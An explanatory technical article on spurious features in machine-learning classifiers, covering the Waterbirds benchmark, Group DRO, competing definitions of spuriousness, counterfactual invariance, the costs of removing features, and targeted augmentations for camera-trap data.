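# Training models to ignore spurious features: when it helps in practice

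## What spurious features are and how training can make a model ignore them

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, but the usual training procedure does not specify which properties of an example it should use. It can therefore reach high accuracy on its training data by relying on a property that accompanies the right answer there but not elsewhere. Researchers call such properties spurious features. Delzer and Bender (2026) collect several cases in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. One network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, so its predictions reflected how common pneumonia was at each hospital instead of the state of the lungs. An image classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. This problem is also called shortcut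 learning, simplicity bias or the Clever Hans effect. Invariance training is a family of methods that try to prevent it by making the model's output stay the same when a spurious feature changes.

### The Waterbirds dataset

The standard small example is a bird classifier that relies on the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut the birds out of photographs in CUB, a dataset with species names and pixel-level outlines, and pasted each bird onto a scene from another dataset, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The scenes show either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and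 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, lists the number of training images in each:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) correctly and the other 240 incorrectly. When a landbird stands in a forest, the bird and the background indicate the same label, so a correct prediction doesn't show which one the model used. Only the two minority groups, where bird and background conflict, can distinguish a model that recognizes birds from one that recognizes backgrounds.

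Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on these pictures in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test set, but only 60.0% on its worst group. The average hides this failure because they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which is about the share it would have in a test set drawn from the same source. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a model could misclassify every such bird in testing and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

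Newer models have the same weakness. The vision-language models CLIP and SigLIP 2 learn from images paired with text and can then sort pictures into categories described in words, with no further training. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) measured their average accuracy on Waterbirds at 74.5% and 72.4%, respectively, but their accuracy in the worst group was 51.3% and 50.9%, about what random guessing would give.

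A larger model does not reliably help either. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each suggest the wrong type of car. Two models with almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, a general recognition benchmark (83.1% and 83.0%), had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Across all the models, worst-group accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the number of parameters, compared with 0.41 with the size of the training dataset. Among models that differed only in size, the larger one did 4.2 points worse on average, but gains and losses were about equally common, so it is safer to conclude that size makes no dependable difference here.

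### Definitions

A *feature* is any property of an input that a model's output could depend on, such as background, colour or text length. An *environment*, which many papers call a "domain", is a source of data with its own statistics, such as one hospital or one camera. A *group* is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. *Distribution shift* is any difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives. The Waterbirds dataset has a shift by design, since the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images.

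Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Take $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as a prediction gets worse. ERM looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i)$$

It pools the data from all environments and gives each example the same weight, so a group counts only in proportion to its size. Someone who needs the model to work for every group wants a different quantity to be small. Write $P_k$ for the distribution of examples in group $k$. The worst-case risk is then the expected loss in whichever group fares worst:

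$$\text{Err}_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \max_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_k}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),\, y)\big]$$

*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls the predictor that minimizes this risk the *optimal robust predictor*. A feature is spurious if this predictor's output does not respond to it, and non-spurious otherwise. Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the groups the model must serve, not on how irrelevant the feature looks. In place of the worst-case risk, experiments usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group.

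*Invariance* is the property that the output stays the same when a given feature changes and the rest of the input does not. In symbols,

$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every change $g$ to that feature. For a bird classifier, $g$ might replace the forest behind a duck with a lake. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write down the same condition for the robust classifier: with the useful features held fixed, its output is identical for any two values of the spurious ones. The condition does not make a model good by itself. A classifier that answers "landbird" to every picture satisfies it perfectly and scores zero on both groups of waterbirds. Training has to secure the invariance while keeping the information that tells one bird from another.

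### Why ordinary training picks up the background

ERM does not need the background to do well on Waterbirds. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the bird's body fully determines the label, so a model that used only the body could bring the training loss to zero. Models trained with ERM use the background anyway, partly because networks extract some features more easily than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy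 on images with a conflicting background fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. It rose again when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. The networks were giving the background more weight than its predictivity justified, partly because it is large and colourful.

Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights, is another reason models use spurious features. A model that uses the background already classifies 95% of the training images correctly and needs to fit only the exceptions. Fitting a few birds by shape takes smaller weights than fitting thousands, and gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the classifier relies on the spurious feature,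 and relies on it more when there are fewer exceptions. They also found that early updates have a lasting effect. If the background agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples, these updates increase its weight in proportion to $2p-1$. Later gradients are so small that reversing the increase takes exponentially long.

The model memorizes the exceptions. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 artificial examples in which a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model fitted all of them, but got fewer than 40% right on test data where the shortcut and label agreed only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut to fit the majority and random noise to fit the rest. This would also explain why a ResNet-50 classifies all 56 training waterbirds on land correctly but still does badly on new ones.

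Most of these proofs concern linear models, but LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, obtained one for a two-layer neural network. The label depends on whether two inputs agree, and a third input is the shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and this suppresses learning of the real signal. Accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as the number of input dimensions grows. The theorem assumes that the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero. For a constant share, which is closer to Waterbirds, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the signal but does not forget the shortcut.

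### Invariance training and Group DRO

Invariance training varies the spurious feature while keeping the label fixed. For example, a developer might paste each training bird onto many random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicts the label. The developer must know what the feature is and have a way to change it, but doesn't need group labels and may not need minority examples. Zaazou and Thomas trained the image-processing half of CLIP to represent a given bird the same way on many random backgrounds. They then fitted a simple classifier on a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, and its worst-group accuracy was above 90%. The conditions were favourable, because their synthetic pictures combined CUB birds with Places scenes, as the test images did.

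The main alternative leaves the pictures alone and changes the quantity that training minimizes. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group in the training data:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{k}\; \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k} \ell(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples in group $k$. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. Group DRO needs no way of altering a background, but it does need a group label on every training example. It also stops short of asking for invariance: a model can have a low loss in all four groups and still shift its output somewhat when the background changes.

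Group DRO works poorly on a large network with default settings. Such a network can fit every training image, at which point no group has any loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% worst-group accuracy this way on Waterbirds, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature, exactly the 41.1% that ERM got. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting everything, raised Group DRO to 84.6% on Waterbirds and lowered ERM to 21.3%. After a wider search over settings the comparison looked like this:

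| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

MultiNLI is a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions. Sampling each group equally often recovers most of the gain on the two image datasets but none of it on MultiNLI. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%. Sagawa and colleagues chose the Waterbirds settings using a validation set with balanced backgrounds, and they warn that a skewed set would make the choice harder and noisier.

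### Three situations

Which methods are open to a practitioner depends on what they know about their data.

The most favourable case is when the people training the model know the spurious feature. They can then write down the changes $g$ and train on altered copies of the inputs, or penalize the model for responding to the feature. If they can also label the feature's value in every training example, they can use Group DRO. The labels need not be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

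In other cases the practitioner has only environment labels, such as the hospital each X-ray came from. These labels show that the sources differ, but not which feature is responsible. Methods for this situation, the best known being invariant risk minimization, are designed to find a predictor that relies only on what stays stable across environments.

Finally, the practitioner may know neither the feature nor the environments, and has to infer groups from the data. *Just Train Twice*, a method from 2021, trains one model, treats the examples it gets wrong as probable members of minority groups, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. The method assumes that the first model learns the spurious feature before the real one, which LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem supports in their simplified setting. Ghosal and colleagues reviewed methods that must infer the spurious features and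 judged that they "offer limited gains in practice". Yet Delzer and Bender report that group labels are rarely available in real applications, so many practitioners start in this position. Once somebody identifies the feature, they can remove it directly, for example by masking the marker on the X-rays.

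## Deciding whether the best predictor would ignore the feature

Before removing a feature, a developer has to decide whether the model would be better without it. Ghosal and colleagues call a feature spurious only if the optimal robust predictor would ignore it. Whether it would ignore the feature depends on the environments the model must work in.

Whether the best predictor would ignore a feature also depends on what other information the input contains. For example, the background may be the only evidence that a blurred picture shows a duck, even if it adds nothing when the picture is sharp. Developers can't check their answer against the optimal robust predictor, because if they had it, they would deploy it. They have to judge how it would behave from what they know about where the model will be used.

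### Birds the model can't always see

Suppose a camera photographs landbirds and waterbirds in equal numbers. The bird is clear in 90% of the photos, and a model that ignores the background classifies 90% of these correctly. In the other 10%, the bird is unrecognizable, so the model has to guess and gets half right. Its accuracy is therefore $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%$ in every environment.

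Now let the model use the background, but only for the unreadable birds. If background and label agree in a share $a$ of the photos, its accuracy is $0.81 + 0.1a$:

| Agreement between background and label ($a$) | Ignoring the background | Using it for unreadable birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 90.5% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 86% | 81% |

If $a$ is at least 0.7 wherever the model will run, the background helps everywhere and is not spurious. If the model must also run in one environment where $a$ is 0.3, its worst-case accuracy is 84% if it uses the background and 86% if it ignores it. The background is therefore spurious only if the model must serve environments where $a$ is 0.5 or less. The exception is when $a$ is below 0.5 in every environment. The best predictor would then use the background in reverse and classify an unreadable bird on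 water as a landbird, so the background would not be spurious.

The gain from using the background is the share of birds that are unreadable multiplied by $a - 0.5$. With 10% of the birds unreadable and $a = 0.7$, the gain is 2 percentage points. If a better camera left only 1% unreadable, the gain would fall to 0.2 points, and a developer unsure about $a$ would lose little by ignoring the background.

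The choice of metric can determine whether the best predictor would ignore the feature before anyone has looked at the environments. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds treats waterbirds on land as a separate population, in which the background never agrees with the label. Anyone who adopts this metric has decided that the background is spurious, even if no real place has an $a$ near zero.

Ordinary photographs include both helpful and misleading backgrounds. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to treating every frequent pairing of object and background as a spurious correlation. In one of their examples, CLIP mistook a tightly cropped car for a plug but recognized it in the full picture. In another, it recognized a cropped apple but called it a tennis ball when the surroundings were visible. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and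 colleagues on part of ImageNet, in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong. A model that ignored backgrounds would lose a lot of information, although the experiment doesn't show that the same backgrounds would help on pictures from elsewhere.

### Other meanings of "spurious"

Researchers seldom define "spurious" by reference to an optimal predictor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to see why researchers called a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers, the reason was that the correlation fails to generalize; in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it is harmful; and in 18%, that a human would not use it. A paper could count more than once. Only 4% used the statistical meaning, a correlation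 that is not causal.

Authors who call a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize rarely specify which data it should generalize to. Bell and Wang point out that every correlation fails under some distribution, so requiring it to hold on "all possible data" would make every correlation spurious. The optimal-predictor definition avoids this problem only because it requires the developer to name the environments.

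Avoiding harm can be a separate reason to ignore a feature. Online comments that mention certain minorities are more often abusive, so a toxicity filter can gain accuracy by treating the mention itself as evidence of abuse. It will then also remove innocent comments that mention those groups. To prevent this, a developer may well want the filter to be invariant to the mention and accept lower average accuracy. The optimal-predictor definition can lead to the same decision if the developer counts innocent comments about each minority as a group on which the filter must perform well.

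Recent papers still define spurious features differently. In *UNMASK* (2026), a label and an attribute are spuriously correlated whenever knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label, i.e. $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$. By that definition, the shape of a duck's bill is as spurious as the pond in the background. The definition works better for listing candidate spurious attributes, and *UNMASK* does follow it with a causal analysis of which attributes the model relies on. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a narrower definition: a feature is spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. Under this definition, the background is spurious at any value of $a$, but the bill is not.

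Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) had earlier reached the same conclusion in a different way. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, they imagine an ideal dataset that gives equal weight to every combination of label and spurious variable, and call a representation spurious if it carries more information than is needed to predict the label in that dataset. In the bird example, this means setting $a$ to 0.5, where the background does not help predict the label. The researchers acknowledge that such data are not available in practice. Constructing the dataset would also require listing the spurious variables first, which is the decision the definition was supposed to help with.

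The choice between these definitions matters most when a non-causal feature is reliable. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that reducing a regression model's dependence on a spurious feature can raise its error on data like its training data. If the deployment data will also resemble the training data, following the causal definition can produce a worse model.

### Stand-ins for a missing cause

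The causal definition is least helpful when the model cannot observe everything that causes the label. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse a small example:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + u, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + v$$

The two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the two noise terms, $u$ and $v$, are independent, each with variance 1. The model's inputs are $C_2$ and $X$, but not $C_1$. Changing $X$ would not change $Y$, so $X$ is not a cause of $Y$, but it does carry information about $C_1$. If the training data contain no shifts, the best linear predictor using only $C_2$ has a mean squared error of 2, and adding $X$ lowers this to 1.5.

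$X$ becomes more useful when the average of $C_1$ shifts. Extra noise in $X$ makes it less useful, and the model does better without it once the variance of that noise exceeds 2. Zuo and Wang compare this to medicine, where a laboratory measurement can stand in for a hidden state of the body until the laboratory changes its procedure.

Unlabelled data from the new environment may not show whether the best predictor would ignore the feature. Extra noise in $C_1$ and extra noise in $X$ change the observed inputs in exactly the same way, but the first makes $X$ a better guide to $Y$ and the second makes it a worse one. No rule based only on the inputs can be right in both cases, so the developer has to know something about which changes are likely.

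Zuo and Wang also tested invariant causal prediction, which keeps only variables with a stable relationship to the outcome. They predicted bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Invariant causal prediction kept none of the variables and predicted a constant, with a mean squared error of 47.4, against 35.1 for ordinary least squares on all four. Their own method, which chooses variables separately for each environment, reached 33.8. On census income data, their method barely improved on least squares (0.614 against 0.617).

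### Counterfactual invariance

Once the developer has decided that a feature should not matter, the requirement needs a precise form. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write $Z$ for the thing that should not influence the prediction and $X(z)$ for the input that would have arisen had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. A predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

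$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, with exceptions of probability zero. This is the earlier condition $f(g(x)) = f(x)$ with the change $g$ spelled out causally: it includes everything that would have followed from a different $Z$. Had the author of a product review been less pleased, for instance, the adjectives would differ, and the review might be shorter as well.

Nobody observes both versions of the same review, so Veitch and colleagues derived statistical properties that every counterfactually invariant predictor must have. A developer can check these properties on ordinary data if $Z$ is recorded. Which property applies depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

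In a bird photograph, the label (the kind of bird) determines what the picture shows, so the appropriate constraint is that the model's output be statistically independent of the background within each label, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Among waterbirds, for example, the outputs should have the same distribution on land as on water. Requiring independence across all the pictures together, $f(X) \perp Z$, would penalize a perfect classifier on the Waterbirds training set. Waterbirds make up 85% of the pictures with water and under 2% of those with land, so a model that identifies every bird correctly must answer "waterbird" far more often on water.

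The other direction arises when a model predicts from the text of a review whether readers will vote it helpful, since readers vote after reading. Let $Z$ be the sentiment of the review. Books might attract both happier reviewers and more generous voters, which would link sentiment to votes through a common cause. Here plain independence, $f(X) \perp Z$, is the right constraint, and independence within each label is wrong. Consider the reviews that readers marked as helpful. A badly written one among them probably owes its votes to generous readers, so it is probably a book review and probably positive. Within that label, writing quality and sentiment are correlated, and a predictor that uses only writing quality would violate the constraint. (If the link comes from how the dataset was selected instead of a common cause, and sentiment has no other bearing on the votes, the within-label constraint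 applies after all.)

Veitch and colleagues enforced each constraint by penalizing the distance between the model's output distributions for different values of $Z$, either overall or within each label. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon clothing reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a signal correlated with the review score. The score causes the text, so the within-label penalty should suit these data. With that penalty, changing the signal changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews. With the overall penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and strong versions of the penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

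A mismatched penalty can make a model more sensitive to a spurious feature. In another test, the model predicted whether a product carried the "Clothing" tag, and the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones to see whether its output changed. The product causes the text, so the within-label penalty was again the right one, and it reduced the model's sensitivity to the swaps, while the overall penalty increased it. On MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, the within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and the overall penalty did not improve it at all. Even the right penalty is only a partial safeguard, because a model can satisfy the statistical constraint without being counterfactually invariant.

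Counterfactual invariance can also exclude features that the best predictor would use. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and readers may vote it more helpful for that reason. The detail is then an effect of sentiment and a cause of the votes. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore this detail, even if it is useful in every environment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor is not, in general, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error. The two coincide under further conditions, chiefly that no part of the input is both affected by $Z$ (here, sentiment) and helpful for predicting the label. Veitch and colleagues call the decision about which dependencies are spurious a "problem-specific judgement".

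### When an invariant representation helps in a new environment

Often the developer has no record of $Z$ and knows only which environment each example came from. Many methods then train a *representation*, an internal summary $\phi(X)$ of the input, to be "domain-invariant" in some sense, and fit the final predictor on top of it. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, ask when this succeeds. They assume that causal relationships stay fixed across environments and that only a hidden common cause of $Y$ and $Z$ changes its distribution. They prove that just three families of causal structure fit this assumption, and that each calls for a different kind of invariance. With $E$ for the environment:

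| Causal structure | Example | Property of an invariant representation | Does the predictor carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Diagnosing an eye disease from retinal photographs, with different lighting in each clinic | $\phi(X) \perp E \mid Y$ | Nearly, if the shares of the labels change little |
| The input causes the label, and the hidden factor also acts on the label directly | Predicting votes for reviews of different product types | $\phi(X) \perp E$ | No guarantee |
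| The hidden factor reaches the label only through the stable part of the input | Predicting a disease from tests that reflect both its causes and its effects | $Y \perp E \mid \phi(X)$ | Yes |

In the retinal example, an invariant model behaves the same way on sick patients in every clinic, and the same way on healthy ones, but the mix of patients can differ. Suppose it misses 30% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. Its error rate is 7.5% where 10% of patients are sick and 10% where 20% are sick, entirely because of the mix. With reviews, book buyers might reward detail and electronics buyers brevity. The same text would then need different predictions, so no fixed predictor would be best for both groups, and removing the influence of sentiment would not help. A guarantee requires extra assumptions, such as a hidden factor whose effect simply adds to that of the text.

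Some benchmark results fit this account. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that methods enforcing $\phi(X) \perp E \mid Y$ consistently beat those enforcing $\phi(X) \perp E$, and Wang and Veitch attribute this to the label causing the input in those benchmarks. Wang and Veitch explained the results after the fact, so the results support the account less strongly than a successful prediction would. They also leave open how often real shifts satisfy their assumption.

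A developer who can alter the spurious feature directly doesn't need to know the causal direction. Wang and Veitch prove that when the alterations cover every value of $Z$ and change nothing else, training the model to represent all altered versions of an input identically yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor under any of the three structures. Real alterations rarely meet both conditions. For example, changing the colours in a bird photograph may change which species it appears to show.

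### What removing a spurious feature can cost

Even a feature that the best predictor would ignore can be worth keeping when training data are scarce. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with linear regression. Khani and Liang compare a full model, which receives the core features $z$ and a spurious feature $s$, with a core model that receives only $z$. The core features determine both the target and $s$ exactly, so $s$ adds no information. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

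In their simplest case the truth is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z = (1, 0)$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$, so it reveals nothing about $z_2$. The core model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and predicts $\hat y = 2z_1$. The full model can fit the example with smaller weights, 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, since $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. Substituting for $s$ gives its prediction in terms of the core features:

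$$\hat y = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

Using the spurious feature amounts to guessing a weight for $z_2$. This guess is more accurate than the core model's weight of zero whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, and it is exactly right at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = -2$, its error is twice the core model's.

With a third core feature, the same model can be right about one unseen feature and wrong about another. Let $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and let the training example again show only $z_1$. The full model then predicts $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. Removing $s$ hurts a group whose members vary mostly in $z_2$ and helps a group whose members vary mostly in $z_3$. In general, the effect of removing $s$ depends on how $s$ and $y$ are related in directions that the training data do not cover, which cannot be determined from the correlation between them. Khani and Liang prove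 that removing $s$ can raise the error even when $s$ and $y$ are independent in both training and test data, so collecting a balanced dataset does not guarantee that removal is harmless.

They looked for the same effects in three classification tasks with small labelled training sets. In Double-MNIST the model must name the left of two handwritten digits, and the right one matches it 90% of the time. In CelebA it must tell whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, and earrings are the spurious feature. The third task is to detect toxic comments, with 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "black" as the spurious features.

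| | Share of data | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
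| Toxic comments, all | 100% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Average accuracy fell in all three tasks, by about one point at most. Accuracy within groups changed much more, and on the two image tasks the worst-off group gained the most. Someone who cares about worst-group accuracy would see the image results as a reason to remove the feature, despite the paper's title. The averages also come from test data in which the spurious correlation still holds, so some loss is expected. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the two models narrowed as the researchers added labelled examples, as the theory predicts.

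The image experiments are a limited test of invariance, because Khani and Liang supplied the spurious feature as an extra input alongside the picture and removed only that input. The pictures given to the core model still showed the earrings or the second digit.

For toxic comment classification, they replaced the identity terms themselves with a neutral token. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, and accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because some comments are toxic only when directed at a particular group, and no model can distinguish them from harmless comments without the identity term. The term was not spurious for those comments. Some labels were also biased. For example, annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

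Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In the linear setting, two correlated spurious features both help fit the data, so the model puts more weight on one when the other is removed. On CelebA, Khani and Liang started with a model that received both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs, then removed hair colour. Accuracy under the worst choice of the earrings input fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. These drops are modest, but a developer who checked only for hair colour would have missed them.

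Unlabelled data can recover much of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the full model to label 50,000 more CelebA photographs, then trained a core model, which never received the earrings input, on these and the original examples. Its average accuracy was 83.2%, close to the full model's 83.5%, and it kept nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings, with 58.7% accuracy on that group.

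## Designing augmentations for a known spurious feature

A developer who wants a model to ignore a feature still needs a way to change that feature without losing useful information. This is difficult with camera traps, which ecologists use to monitor wildlife. Each camera stays in one place, so its photographs share nearly the same background, and species classifiers do much worse on cameras that contributed no training data. Pasting the animals onto random backgrounds would stop a model from relying on a particular arrangement of trees. But it would also put African elephants in Guatemalan forests, so the model could no longer learn that habitat is good evidence about species.

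Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) proposed *targeted augmentations* in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. These randomize the spurious features and preserve the useful ones, including useful ones that differ between environments.

### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues classify features by whether they vary between environments and whether they help to predict the label across all the environments the model might meet:

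| Kind of feature | Varies between environments | Predicts the label | Example from camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No | Yes | The animal |
| Noise | No | No | Which way the animal faces |
| Environment-dependent and robust | Yes | Yes | Savanna or forest |
| Environment-dependent and spurious | Yes | No | Whether there are two trees or three |

*Generic* augmentations, such as flips and rotations, randomize only the noise. *Domain-invariant* augmentations randomize everything that depends on the environment, including both the trees and the habitat. *Targeted* augmentations randomize the trees but keep the habitat.

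The third column of the table describes the whole population of environments, and a small training set can differ from it. For example, if the only camera facing three trees happens to be where elephants pass, the number of trees will predict elephants in the training data.

Habitat counts as robust here because Gao and colleagues want good average performance on new cameras that monitor wild animals, and nobody expects those cameras to photograph Kenyan species in Guatemala. Habitat is also sometimes the best evidence available, since many of the animals are blurred, distant or half hidden. A developer whose model had to handle zoo photographs might have to treat habitat as spurious.

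### Why more photographs from the same cameras don't help

Gao and colleagues analysed the three kinds of augmentation in a linear model. Each environment has two sets of hidden attributes, $\mu_{\text{rob}}$ and $\mu_{\text{spu}}$, drawn independently from normal distributions with variance $\tau^2$. The outcome depends on the object and on the robust attributes:

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{rob}}^\top \mu_{\text{rob}} + \varepsilon$$

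The model receives only noisy versions of the attributes, $x_{\text{rob}}$ and $x_{\text{spu}}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The ratio $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ measures how much environments differ compared with the variation within each one, and the analysis assumes it is greater than 1.

Across all environments, $x_{\text{spu}}$ is independent of $y$. In the training data, though, each value of $\mu_{\text{spu}}$ occurs with only one value of $\mu_{\text{rob}}$. A model can therefore recognize the camera from its trees and infer the habitat from the camera. Only adding cameras can break this link, because more pictures from the same cameras would contain the same pairs of values.

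To isolate this effect, suppose there are $D$ training environments with unlimited examples from each. Let $p$ be the number of environment-dependent features, robust and spurious together, and let $\beta$ be their true weights, which are zero for the spurious ones. Least squares then gives these features the weights

$$\hat\theta = (\sigma^2 I + M)^{-1} M \beta, \qquad M = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \mu^{(d)}\mu^{(d)\top}$$

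where $\mu^{(d)}$ contains all the attributes of environment $d$. With fewer environments than features, the training environments do not differ at all along $p - D$ directions, and the learned weights in those directions are zero. On average, a share $1 - D/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$ lies there. The problem is *underspecified*: the data contain too few environments to determine the weights.

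The resulting losses are easiest to compare with the most that the environment-dependent features can contribute. Using them in the best possible way lowers the mean squared error by

$$K = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{rob}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

Gao and colleagues prove the following about the expected error in new environments, beyond that of the best predictor:

| Training | Expected excess error |
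|---|---|
| No augmentation, or generic augmentation | At least $K(1 - D/p)$ when $D < p$ |
| Domain-invariant augmentation | Exactly $K$ for every $D$ |
| Targeted augmentation | At most $K\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{rob}})}{D(1+r\gamma^2)^2}\right)$ for large enough $D$ |

Here $p_{\text{rob}}$ is the number of robust environment-dependent features, and $r$ is any number between 0 and 1 that satisfies $D > 2(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{rob}})/(1-r)^2$. Randomizing the spurious features forces their weights to zero, so the number of environments only has to be large compared with $p_{\text{rob}}$ rather than $p$. Domain-invariant augmentation loses all of $K$ because it also forces the robust weights to zero.

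With 5 robust features, 500 spurious ones, $\gamma^2 = 10$ and 200 training environments, the model loses at least 60% of $K$ without augmentation. It loses at most about 6% with targeted augmentation (setting $r = 0.23$) and 100% with domain-invariant augmentation.

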